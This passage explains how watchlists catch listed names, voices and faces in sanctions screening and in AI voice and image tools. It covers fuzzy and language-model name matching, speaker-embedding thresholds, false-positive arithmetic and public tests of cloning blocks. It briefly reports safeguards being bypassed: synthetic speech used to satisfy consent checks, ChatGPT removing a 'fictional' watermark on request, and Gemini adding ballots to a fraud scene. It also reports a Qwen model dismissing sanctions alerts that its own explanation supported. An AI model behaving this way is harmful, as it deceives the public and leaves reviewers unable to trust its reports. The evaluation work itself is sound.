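Soundex gets the Kovalev example right. "Kovalev" and "Kovalyov" both become K141, while "Kovalenko" becomes K145. "Dmitry" and "Dmitrii" also share a code. But a code this short fits many names. "Kobelev", a different Russian surname, is also K141, so a bank that relied on Soundex would stop a Dmitry Kobelev. It would also miss some true variants, such as "Evgeny" and "Yevgeny", which get different codes because they start with different letters.

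The inventors of these codes mostly had European languages in mind. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* warns that the organisation's phonetic matching doesn't support writing systems without an alphabet, and that fuzzy comparison between different writing systems produces more errors.

Phonetic matching works better as one step in a procedure. *JRC-Names* (2013) describes a multilingual database that took in about 1,000 new names a day. Its software transliterated each name into Latin letters, normalised the spelling and removed the vowels. It then calculated edit distance only for names with the same consonants, and automatically merged pairs that were similar enough. The developers set the similarity threshold for almost perfect precision, to avoid treating two people as one, whereas a bank that fears a fine for missing someone would set it lower. They left further variants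 to be added by hand.

### Matching word by word

Token methods split names into words, or tokens, before comparing them. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order, so "Kovalev Dmitry" and "Dmitry Kovalev" become identical. Token set separates the words that two names share from those that only one has, so a missing patronymic doesn't lower the score. As a result, "Dmitry Kovalev" gets a perfect score against any longer name that contains both words.

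Some token methods also give rare words more weight. In a list with hundreds of Dmitrys, the forename does little to identify someone. Van Gennip and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on police interview cards, academic citations and restaurant listings, and found that comparing whole words worked better than comparing groups of three letters. They also tried a hybrid that treated two words as the same if their Jaro-Winkler score was above 0.90. It beat plain word matching under some settings but not others.

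Weighting can help with Kovalev, but it can also put a different innocent customer at the top. On surnames alone, the listed person ranks above the stranger, because "Kovalyov" has an edit-distance similarity of 0.75 to "Kovalev" and "Kovalenko" has 0.67. The stranger's identical forename reverses that order. If the bank scores the words separately, the listed person comes out ahead only when the forename counts for less than about 22 per cent of the total. At 20 per cent, though, an unrelated Pavel Kovalev scores 0.80 and overtakes both.

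### What a birth date adds

Better string comparison can't solve the whole problem because different people can share a name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, both named Khalid Mehmood. A rule-based program from OpenSanctions gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although the men have different fathers and national identity numbers.

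Banks therefore combine the name with other details. Kim and Yang describe a scorecard common in the Netherlands that gives up to 70 points for the name and 15 each for an exact match on date and place of birth. If Kovalyov's passport matches the list on both, he gets 75 per cent of the 70 points for the name and 30 for the birth details, a total of 82.5. Kovalenko gets about 57 for the name and none for the birth details, so a threshold of 80 now separates the two.

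This works only if the list and the customer record both contain the details. Without them, Kovalyov drops to 52.5 points and Kovalenko is ahead again. Some software avoids this by subtracting points for conflicting details instead of adding points for matching ones. OpenSanctions lowers a score when birth dates, countries or genders differ, so a missing birth date leaves the score unchanged.

Requiring an exact birth date is also risky, since people mistype dates as well as names. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) built a test from 7,103 entries on the UK and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Half of the customers who represented listed people had a slightly wrong birth date, for example with the day and month reversed. A rule requiring an exact match dismissed 49 per cent of the alerts on listed people. A more tolerant rule cleared customers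 only when the dates truly conflicted. It missed a few listed people, which Huyut traced to a mistake in the test data.

### Aliases and the Bank of Scotland case

The most direct way to handle a variant spelling is to add it to the list. If Kovalev's entry includes "Dmitrii Kovalyov" as an alias, the name on his passport matches exactly and scores 1. Kovalenko's best score is still 0.81, because his name is even less similar to the alias than to the main entry. The bank can then raise its threshold to 0.90 and flag Kovalev without flagging Kovalenko.

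Bank of Scotland's sanctions screening missed the passport spelling of a customer's name, although that spelling was in the bank's commercial list of politically exposed persons. OFSI did not name the customer, but a Reuters report carried by RTÉ cited a person familiar with the matter who identified him as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former high-ranking figure in the Russian government. Ovsyannikov received a 40-month prison sentence in 2025 for money laundering and breaching sanctions.

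OFSI said the match was missed because the software did not treat the changed letters as equivalent and because nobody had added enough alternative spellings to the sanctions list. Fixing either problem might have been enough to catch the name. British rules don't require a bank to buy a commercial sanctions list, but OFSI expects banks with greater exposure to sanctions either to buy one or to add variants themselves. The bank already had the spelling, which OFSI counted against it when setting the £160,000 fine. OFSI also criticised the bank's staff training for not reflecting the greater risk from Russian sanctions after 2022.

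Huyut's test suggests that matching depends heavily on having the right name variants. The software used a token-set method to compare a customer's name with every name in an entry, and raised an alert if any scored at least 85 out of 100. Huyut then added embeddings of the names, which could also use the original script. The table shows the share of listed people each version found. Each row includes 200 invented customers.

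| Customer's name, compared with the list | Fuzzy matching | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the main name | 100% | 100% |
| Identical to a listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Words reordered or one missing | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Screening missed few people because of typing errors, but it missed nearly a third of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. For example, Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish, which changes the word breaks as well as the letters. A program generated the test spellings by rule, so the rates for real customers may be higher or lower. Still, a Turkish bank could reasonably add Turkish spellings to its list before buying more advanced software.

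Most lists could include many more aliases. Smith and colleagues found that only 13.8 per cent of the records in their collection, which covers companies as well as people, included any alias. But somebody has to think of a variant or find it in a document before adding it to the list, and each new name gives the software more to compare. Short or common aliases can also trigger many false positives. OpenSanctions gives the example of "ISIS", which is also a company name, a river and a woman's first name.

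### The Federal Reserve study of language models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, has learned from so much text that it can often tell an ordinary abbreviation from a different name. In September 2025, Allen and Hatfield published a comparison of such models with fuzzy matching. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries, and paired each with an identical copy, something unrelated, a plausible variant and a similar-looking name or address that was supposed to be different. This made 2,756 comparisons for each model. For example, "NPC International" was meant to match "N.P.C. Int'l" but not "NVC International".

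They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, and asked each model to rate every pair from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with four fuzzy methods, including Levenshtein and Jaro-Winkler, and with a stronger combination that chose among several methods and ran on normalised text. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than that combination and detected 11 per cent more true matches. The smaller models detected just as many and produced 80 per cent fewer false positives.

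The fuzzy methods gave similar average scores to true variants and lookalikes, which is the Kovalev problem. The language models mostly scored lookalikes below 10 and true variants above 90. Raising the threshold therefore hardly changed the language models' results, but it made the fuzzy methods miss more true matches.

Part of the language models' advantage came from being compared with weak fuzzy methods. On raw text, the models detected 40 per cent more matches than the average fuzzy method. Normalisation reduced that lead to about 17 per cent, and the stronger combination reduced it to 11 per cent. A bank with a poor system could therefore improve it a good deal by adding a list of abbreviations. Normalisation did not narrow the gap in false positives, where the models kept a clear advantage.

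The test may also make the language models look better than they are. Allen and Hatfield asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent the variants and lookalikes, then reviewed them. One lookalike for "Havin Bank Limited" was "Haven Banking Co.", and the correct answer was that they were different. A bank that received a payment for Haven Banking Co. would want someone to check it, because a clerk could easily mistype Havin that way. Some alerts that the study counts as false positives are therefore ones a cautious bank would prefer to have.

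The study also left out personal names. Allen and Hatfield say they did not try to assess the many phonetic transliterations of people's names on OFAC's lists. All ten countries in the study use the Latin alphabet. A bank therefore can't infer from the 92 per cent figure how well a language model would match Kovalev with Kovalyov.

### Speed and the cascade

The larger language models took about three minutes, on average, to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. At that rate, 0.45 seconds per comparison, a larger model would take 53 minutes to check one customer against all 7,103 entries in Huyut's test one after another.

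Allen and Hatfield proposed a cascade that uses methods needing little computation for the easy cases. The system first accepts any exact match. For the remaining pairs, it calculates a fuzzy-match score, rejecting those below 45 and accepting those above 98. It sends only the pairs in between to a language model.

This cut the average time for 400 comparisons from 180 seconds to 99, and to 49 with the fastest of the larger models, with almost no loss of accuracy. They chose the limits of 45 and 98 using results from the same test, so another bank would have to find its own. Half of the test pairs were deliberately hard. In a real bank, most customers don't resemble anyone on the list, so the cascade should save a much larger share of the work. They suggest the cascade for payments, which can't wait, and see room for wider use of language models when a customer opens an account or applies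 for a loan.

### Language models and personal names

Other researchers have since tested language models on matching records that include people. Smith and colleagues released 755,540 pairs of records that OpenSanctions had judged to refer to the same entity or to different ones. More than a third were pairs of people. On samples from this collection, the rule-based program had a recall of 99.4 per cent and a precision of 84.5 per cent. GPT-4o, with 99.1 and 98.8 per cent, found almost as many true matches and raised far fewer false alerts. A third of the pairs followed automatically from other matches, which raises every system's score. The language models made most of their mistakes on names in different scripts and on small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart.

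Those weaknesses matter for sanctions screening. Huyut gave three freely downloadable models a written bank policy and the alerts that fuzzy matching had raised, and asked them to dismiss an alert only on clear evidence. For every 1,000 customers, the tolerant date rule passed 24.4 innocent people to a senior reviewer. The models passed on between 0.6 and 16.9, mainly because they could distinguish similar surnames, as the Kovalenko example requires.

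The models also dismissed between 17 and 24 of 1,097 listed people. When 21 customers whose birth dates Huyut had generated wrongly are excluded, the date rule missed no listed people and no model passed the safety test. The original analysis included those customers and suggested that the models were about as safe as the rule. DeepSeek's model treated small date errors as real conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Google's Gemma sometimes treated a name with its words reordered as a different person's. Alibaba's Qwen often analysed an alert correctly and then dismissed it anyway, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

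Huyut suggests using a simple rule to compare the dates and a language model to judge only the names, but has not tested this. The proposal makes sense because a rule can compare two dates without error, while a model gets it right 98 per cent of the time. This approach would also be easier to explain to a regulator, which is the reason OpenSanctions gives for developing conventional matching tools first.

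### Names in prompts

A prompt filter in an image generator can use all of these methods to find listed names. Normalisation removes differences in capitals and punctuation, and fuzzy matching catches many typing errors. But a user can instead identify a politician by office or by a famous event. Such a description shares few letters with the name, so no string comparison will connect the two, though a language model trained on text about the person may.

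OpenSanctions has found that such background knowledge and context can help a lot. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes using one language model to propose which records belong together and another to look for reasons to doubt the proposal. In one case, two Chinese politicians had matching names, birth months and ethnicity. The second model flagged that one represented Ningxia and the other Gansu in the National People's Congress, and sent the pair to a human. The models also make odd mistakes. Some have treated a later move from defence minister to prime minister as doubtful because the jobs are so different.

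Recognition is less reliable outside the Latin alphabet. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 601 pairs of names, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. The models were asked whether both names belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, a small Qwen model recognised 35.1 per cent of the true pairs when the names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5 per cent when they were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. It almost never matched the names of two different people. A provider that tested its filter only in English would miss this gap between scripts.

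Much of the error came from the model answering no too often. When Gopal and colleagues shifted the threshold at which its internal score counted as a yes, the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs rose from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent in Marathi. Setting a separate threshold for each language may therefore improve a provider's filter considerably. The models tested were fairly small, and the best current ones probably recognise more aliases in more scripts, but the experiment doesn't measure how many more.

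An AI company would have to change the cascade before using it on prompts. A prompt that describes a listed person without naming them would usually get a very low fuzzy score, so the system would release it before it reached the language model. The provider would have to send the model every prompt, or at least every prompt that seems to concern a real person. The added delay would matter less than in a payment system, because users already wait for an image.

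Without a birth date to separate Kovalev from Kovalenko, the provider may be able to use the rest of the prompt. If someone asks for a birthday card for "my colleague Dmitry Kovalenko", a language model could treat this as some evidence that he isn't the listed man, but the user may not be telling the truth.

Language models are also likely to recognise famous people best, because their training data contains the most text about them. String matching works equally well for a president and a candidate for the town council, provided both names are on the list. A provider that extended its list to local politicians would therefore still need the older methods and a good list of aliases.

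## Recognising a listed person's voice or face

A user can try to clone a politician's voice without typing the politician's name, by uploading a recording and labelling it "narrator 2". The tool can then identify the politician only from the sound. An image tool has the same problem when someone uploads a photograph without naming the person in it.

### How a recording becomes a score

The provider first needs reference recordings of everyone on the watchlist, such as speeches and interviews. It runs them through an encoder, a neural network that turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder has learned from many recordings of known speakers to place embeddings of the same person's voice close together and those of different people's voices further apart. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven public speech models whose embeddings contain between 192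 and 1,024 numbers. No single number shows a speaker's pitch or accent, and the numbers are useful only as a set. A provider can keep one embedding for each reference recording or average several into one.

When a user uploads a recording, the same encoder turns it into an embedding, and the tool compares this with every embedding on file. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, each with n numbers,

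cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, that is, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For simplicity, suppose an embedding has two numbers and a listed senator's is (3, 4). An upload with the embedding (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, and one with (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. If the threshold is 0.70, the tool refuses the first upload and clones the second.

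ElevenLabs calls its own block proprietary and doesn't describe how it compares voices. Face recognition commonly uses the same arithmetic, with an encoder trained on photographs.

### Why a longer list causes more false alarms

Each added name is another chance of a mistake. Let f be the probability that an unlisted person's voice scores above the threshold against any one listed person. A single comparison then comes out right with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them come out right with probability (1 − f)^N, and the probability of at least one false match is

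1 − (1 − f)^N

The table shows the result for an f of 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 comparisons.

| People on the list | Chance that an unlisted person's upload raises an alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 7,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

ElevenLabs' list, with hundreds of names, would be near the third row. Adding every American state legislator would move it to about the fifth. Doubling a short list almost doubles the false alarms. They rise more slowly as the list gets longer because many of the extra mistakes fall on uploads that the tool would already refuse.

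A provider that extended its list from 500 people to 10,000 and wanted to keep false alarms at 5 per cent would have to cut f to about one in 195,000. It would need either a better encoder or a higher threshold, and a higher threshold would make the tool miss more recordings of listed people. Adding thousands of council candidates without improving the encoder or accepting more false alarms would therefore slightly weaken the president's protection.

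The formula assumes that matching one listed person doesn't change the chance of matching another, which isn't true of real voices. A man with a deep voice may resemble a dozen deep-voiced politicians and none of the others. False matches are then concentrated in a few uploads, so fewer people get a false alarm than the formula predicts.

Data on Japanese voice actors from *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) can be used to check how much this matters. Kato compared recordings of 65 freelance actors with a roster of about 1,100 other actors. With a general-purpose encoder, a freelancer's recording wrongly matched 3.9 people on the roster on average, which gives an f of about 0.0035. The formula then predicts that 98 per cent of the recordings would match at least one wrong person, but 49 per cent did.

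The prediction was closer when wrong matches were rarer. With an encoder trained on Japanese voice actors, clones of the same freelancers each matched between 0.17 and 0.25 wrong people on average. From these averages, the formula predicts that 16 to 22 per cent of clones would have a false match. The actual figures were 14 and 18 per cent.

The value of f also varies from person to person. A listed person with an ordinary voice will attract more false matches than one with a very distinctive voice, and a list of one country's newsreaders will probably cause more confusion than an equally long list of presidents from around the world. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect but not to the exact rate. Kato also measured how often the closest voice belonged to the wrong actor as the roster grew from 100 to about 1,100. The rate roughly doubled for the general encoder,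 from 7 to 14 per cent, and rose from 1 to 2.5 per cent for the specialised one. Both increases are large, but much smaller than the elevenfold growth of the roster.

### The voice-actor study

Kato examined whether similarity scores could protect actors from unauthorised clones. The system's watchlist is the set of enrolled actors, meaning those whose reference recordings it holds. If a suspicious recording matches an enrolled actor, the system names that actor. The full collection contained about 63 hours of speech by 1,168 actors, mostly from agencies' demo recordings, cut into pieces of three or four seconds.

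For each piece, Kato checked whether the closest other piece came from the same actor. The general encoder, which was trained mainly on English speech, got 13.3 per cent wrong, and the specialised encoder got 2.7 per cent wrong. Kato then combined four encoders and tried several statistical methods of reordering the candidates. The lowest error rate for this combination was 2.6 per cent, on a smaller roster of about 500.

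A better threshold can't remove these errors. If an actor's recording lies closer to a colleague's voice than to the actor's own other recordings, every threshold that accepts the right person also accepts the wrong one. Kato concludes that the remaining mistakes come from where the encoders place the voices. Retraining an encoder might still help, judging by the specialised one, but Kato didn't test this.

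Even the 2.6 per cent error rate is optimistic, because the closest piece could come from the same recording, with the same microphone and mood. When Kato required it to come from a different recording, the error rate rose to 13.0 per cent for the combination, 13.9 for the specialised encoder and 25.8 for the general encoder. A provider usually faces this harder task, since its reference for a president may be a speech while the user uploads an interview.

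Voice actors are an extreme case because one actor may narrate a documentary, play a child and shout through a battle scene. On one measure, Kato found them about 23 times harder to tell apart than professional speakers reading neutral sentences. The gap shrank to 2.6 times when the comparison group also whispered and spoke in falsetto, so most of the difficulty seems to come from variation in each actor's voice rather than similarity between actors. In an earlier test that Kato cites, the error rate for ten female voice actors was 2.6 per cent when both recordings used the same character style and 25.1 per cent when the styles differed. A block should therefore recognise a politician who always sounds much the same more reliably than a comedian.

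Some of these confusions would do no harm in a cloning tool, because a tool that mistakes one listed person for another still refuses the upload. The harmful mistakes are missing a listed person and matching someone who isn't on the list. It also matters who was matched if a listed person has given permission for a clone, or if somebody uses the match as evidence in a dispute.

#### Clones and the wrong actor

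Kato then cloned actors' voices with publicly available software and checked whom the system named. The next table shows the results for one program's clones of 120 enrolled actors. The bottom row uses the threshold at which the system makes the two kinds of error equally often on real recordings, and the rows above it use stricter thresholds.

| False matches allowed between real voices | General encoder: right actor recognised | General encoder: wrong actor named | Specialised encoder: right actor recognised | Specialised encoder: wrong actor named |
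|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| About 5% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 69.7% | 0.3% |
| About 10% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| Equal errors | 68.2% | 19.0% | 81.8% | 1.5% |

"Wrong actor named" means that an innocent actor had the highest score and that score was above the threshold. With the general encoder, the threshold that nearly eliminates false accusations also misses six out of seven clones. The specialised encoder does better in every row but still misses 18 per cent of the clones at its most lenient setting.

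The results for the 65 freelancers matter most for people outside a list. None of the freelancers was enrolled, so every match for them was false. The general encoder matched between 46 and 54 per cent of their clones with an enrolled actor, depending on the cloning program. Its rate for their real recordings was similar, because the crowded roster causes false matches whether or not a voice has been cloned.

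Missed clones seem to have a different cause. Clones of the same actor lie close to each other, so the encoders do capture whom they imitate. But the encoders place synthetic speech as a whole in a slightly different region from real speech, so a threshold that fits real recordings fits clones less well. This mainly affects anyone who searches finished audio for copies of a listed voice, because a tool that screens uploads usually compares one real recording with another.

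The choice of encoder also affected who was misidentified. The general encoder misidentified women in 24.5 per cent of cases and men in 6.3 per cent, compared with 2.1 and 2.9 per cent for the specialised encoder. Agencies had published a gender for fewer than half the actors, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its disappearance with the specialised encoder suggests that the general encoder's training data caused it. A provider that protects politicians in many countries with an encoder trained mostly on English may therefore protect some of them much less well than others, and its average score would not show this.

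One threshold doesn't suit everybody. With the general encoder, the best threshold ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 depending on the actor. A shared threshold rejected more than a fifth of genuine recordings for 63 per cent of the actors. A provider could reduce such errors by setting a separate threshold for each listed person.

Kato recommends specialised encoders, individual thresholds and human review of uncertain cases, and opposes automatic penalties based on similarity alone. When the general encoder left the least certain half of its decisions open, its error rate on the rest fell from 13.3 to 4.4 per cent, but people would have to review many recordings. The makers of the specialised encoder reportedly built it from the speech in commercial visual novels without the actors' consent. Kato advises against deploying this one and found no ready-made alternative built with consent.

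### Which clones listeners accept

An encoder's score doesn't show whether a person would be fooled. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared 9,800 pairs of recordings. The speakers were 100 celebrities, and a commercial text-to-speech system generated the clones. In each trial, the listener heard a real recording of a celebrity, then a second recording, and judged whether both came from the same person.

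| Second recording | Average share of listeners who answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Same speaker in a different recording | 69% |
| Clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker | 26% |
| Clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners rejected the clone in 41 per cent of responses, only ten percentage points more often than they rejected genuine recordings of the person made on another day (31 per cent).

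Acceptance varied widely between clones. In 58 per cent of the pairs most listeners accepted the clone, in 26 per cent most rejected it, and in the rest the vote was tied. Each pair had only about ten judgements, so some of the variation is due to chance. In nearly four-fifths of all trials, listeners couldn't name the celebrity. Earlier research found that people are less likely to hear one speaker as two when they know the voice. Listeners who know the voice might therefore accept a good clone more readily than these did, although they might also notice small flaws.

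The speech models predicted the listeners' answers fairly well. The best one, Resemblyzer, agreed with the majority on 79 per cent of the pairs that had a majority, a higher rate of agreement than 72 per cent of individual listeners had with the others. Yet it was mediocre at identifying who had actually spoken, with an error rate of 12 per cent. Models with error rates below 2 per cent predicted the listeners' answers no better. The models also tended to overestimate how much clones sounded like the same person to listeners. At the same high similarity score, listeners answered "same person" less often for synthetic speech than for real speech.

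The provider therefore has to choose what its block should recognise. To check whether an upload is a recording of a listed person, it would naturally use the model that makes the fewest errors about the true speaker. If it checks finished audio to prevent deception, it should care more about who listeners would think is speaking. Tang and Groh suggest training models on listeners' judgements for such purposes, but none of the models they tested had been trained this way.

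All 100 speakers were public figures who spoke American English, mostly in interviews and podcasts. Tang and Groh say they can't compare how people perceive the voices of public figures and private individuals. The 41 per cent therefore doesn't show how often a mother would reject a clone of her son. They repeated the test with ten new speakers and a different cloning system, but that sample was too small to show whether the overrating of clones is specific to the first system.

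### Sound-alikes and lookalikes

A similarity check detects resemblance, whether or not anyone has copied a listed person. A tool may therefore refuse to clone a user's own voice because it happens to sound like a listed senator's. Kato's freelancers had this problem, but they were skilled speakers in the same profession as the people on the roster. Ordinary users would probably have fewer false matches against a list of politicians.

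A voice-matching system can mistake even a fictitious voice for a listed person's. Kato generated 60 such voices from written descriptions, with no recording to imitate. The general encoder matched 17 per cent of them with an enrolled actor, and the specialised encoder matched 12 per cent. On the general encoder, a typical false match scored higher than most pairs of genuine recordings of one person, so the score alone didn't always reveal the mistake.

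However, a tool that required both encoders to agree would have matched none of the 60 fictitious voices. The sample is small, and such a tool would also miss more listed people, but checking borderline scores with a second encoder might be an easy way to remove coincidental matches.

Having an employee listen helps less than one might expect, because people often mistake two speakers for one. Tang and Groh's listeners did so in 26 per cent of responses, although the pairs were deliberately difficult, with speakers of the same gender, accent group and age band. Kato cites a preliminary test of 798 regular viewers of an online performer who appears as an animated character. When one recording was of that performer and the other was of somebody else, 56 per cent said the two were the same person. If the provider accepts a live recording after a refusal, someone who merely sounds like a listed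 person can offer better evidence than a reviewer's judgement by ear.

An impressionist raises the opposite problem. A perfect speaker-recognition system would let through a recording of a comedian imitating a president, because the president isn't the one speaking, and the tool would produce a voice that many people take for the president's. A system that judged voices by how they sound to listeners would refuse the recording, but it would also refuse the senator's natural double. Blended voices are harder still to classify, because they have no true speaker to recognise. Most of Tang and Groh's pairs used mixtures of two celebrities' voices, and on average 38 per cent of listeners accepted the mixture as the first celebrity.

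Faces are ambiguous in the same way, most clearly for identical twins. A face embedding records what someone looks like, so a tool that listed a politician would probably also refuse photographs of the politician's twin, and perhaps of a professional lookalike. The error rates for voices don't apply to faces, because the encoders and the sources of variation are different. An image tool may have more evidence of identity than a voice tool, since the prompt or the background can suggest who is in the picture. But viewers can mistake a picture of a lookalike for one of the politician whatever the prompt said, so a provider worried about deception has a reason to refuse it too.

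### How blocks have held in tests

The most informative public test of voice blocks is still the one from May 2024 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers tested the six most popular cloning tools by web traffic on the voices of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union, using about two minutes of speech from one public video of each politician. They asked every tool to produce five false statements in each voice, for example that the speaker had misused campaign funds or that bomb threats had delayed the election, for a total of 40 attempts per tool and 240 in all. An attempt counted as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

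| Tool | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Total | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

The 80 per cent mostly reflects how few companies had a block. ElevenLabs blocked all five statements for each of the five American and British politicians it protected, 25 in total, but none of the 15 attempts with the three politicians from the European Union. Its system therefore recognised every politician it seems to have been set up to detect.

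The 25 out of 25 result is weaker evidence of good recognition than it appears. The block acts on the uploaded recording, and the researchers used one recording per politician, so the result amounts to about five successes. A system that caught only 60 per cent of such recordings would catch five in a row about one time in thirteen. The test also included no ordinary voices, so it did not measure false positives. Reporters got past ElevenLabs' block in 2024, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. The company told NPR that there was "further work to be done" and that it hoped competitors would add similar features, OPB reported.

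Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, which tested AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool the center asked for deceptive election images, video or audio produced some convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and one of a memo on government letterhead about ineligible voters.

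In October the researchers reran their prompts on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now responded to the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas before it had sometimes produced realistic pictures. Meta AI had become more permissive and made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

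These tests used invented people and documents, so they don't measure how well any tool recognises a listed face or voice. They do show that a safeguard can weaken within six months, and that a result from 2024 is weak evidence about a product in late 2026. ElevenLabs has expanded its list since then and may well catch more voices now, but there is no public success rate to confirm this.

Ahmed also found that two versions of ChatGPT behaved differently earlier in 2026. One put a "fictional" watermark on a fake Homeland Security memo and refused to remove it, while the faster version removed it on request. OpenAI has since fixed this. A watchlist block could fail in the same way if a company applied it on its website but forgot its mobile app or an older model.

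### When another tool has no block

A provider's watchlist applies only to its own products. In the 2024 test, ElevenLabs blocked a user from cloning Joe Biden's voice, but Speechify and PlayHT blocked no cloning attempts, so the user could have switched to either. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies still failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

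New services keep appearing, and some have no watchlist. *Alania-2* (November 2026) describes a Turkish cloning service whose developers have no policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. They acknowledge that for its quickest clones, the only safeguard against misuse is the user's own statement of consent. A Turkish minister on ElevenLabs's watchlist would have no such block on this service.

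A permissive tool can also undermine a stricter one. Three of the companies in the 2024 test required a particular spoken statement before they would clone a voice, and the researchers met this requirement with speech from another cloning tool. Callum Hood, the campaign group's head of research, told NPR that if some tools are vulnerable, this "actually makes all of them more vulnerable". Ahmed describes a similar case with images. The video and image tool Runway produced a scene of someone tampering with post but left out the ballots that would have made it look like fraud. Google's Gemini added the ballots when the researchers asked.

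Watchlists are even harder to enforce on models that anyone can download. *RVCBench* (2026), which compares voice-cloning models, calls unauthorised cloning "inexpensive and scalable". One model it covers, Fish-Speech, handles eight languages and is small enough to run on a home computer, with 390 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). When software runs on the user's own machine, no company sees the recording being cloned. The developers could include a watchlist, but a user with the code could delete it. Kato, an independent researcher, used public software to make 2,640 clones of enrolled actors without their agreement, and no watchlist prevented it. Kato used the clones only for measurement.

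A block at a popular company still helps somewhat, because many people who would try a prank on a familiar website won't install software for it. It is least effective against a determined forger, and driving that person to a downloaded model leaves no account to trace or ban. ElevenLabs, by contrast, says it can trace generated audio to the account that made it, and it banned the account behind the fake Biden call.

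## What false positives cost and who pays

Even if a voice-cloning tool recognises nearly every listed person, most of its refusals can be mistaken, because very few users try to clone a listed voice.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose the tool receives 1,000,000 cloning requests, of which 500 target a listed person. If its recall is 95 per cent, it stops 475 of the 500 and misses 25. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,500 requests, it stops 9,995 that don't target anyone on the list. Only 475 of its 10,470 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 4.5 per cent.

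The result is surprising because both error rates look small, but 1 per cent of a huge group is far more than 95 per cent of a tiny one. If p is the share of requests that target a listed person (the base rate), r is recall and w is the share of other requests that the tool wrongly flags, then

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, the odds that a request targets a listed person are about 1 to 2,000. A request that does is 95 times as likely to raise an alert as one that doesn't, so an alert changes the odds to 95 to 2,000, or about 1 to 21. The alert is strong evidence, but it is still much more likely to be a mistake.

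Precision can change while the tool stays the same. If ten times as many requests target listed people in the weeks before an election, precision rises to about 32 per cent. If pranksters learn about the block and stop trying, precision falls, even though the block worked. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This tool handles 99.0 per cent of requests correctly, but a tool with no watchlist would score 99.95 per cent, because it would get only the 500 requests wrong.

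A higher threshold lets more listed voices through, and how many more depends on how well the system tells voices apart. The table assumes that the scores of listed voices and of other voices follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to produce the rates above. Real scores will be less regular, but the pattern should be similar.

| Threshold | Listed voices stopped | Listed voices missed | Other requests stopped | Precision |
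|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 495 | 5 | 49,975 | 1.0% |
| As in the example | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Higher | 405 | 95 | 1,000 | 29% |
| Highest | 300 | 200 | 100 | 75% |

Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the one in the example prevents about 2,000 wrong refusals for each additional listed voice that the tool misses. The next step up prevents about 130, and the last step only about nine. The provider has to decide how many wrong refusals are as bad as one successful clone. A fake clip of a president telling voters to stay at home could easily do more harm than stopping 130 people from narrating a video, while a joke clip of a pop singer probably wouldn't. A provider could therefore set a lower threshold for candidates than for singers. It would also have to account for the length of its list, since each added name increases the number of wrong refusals.

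### False alerts in banks

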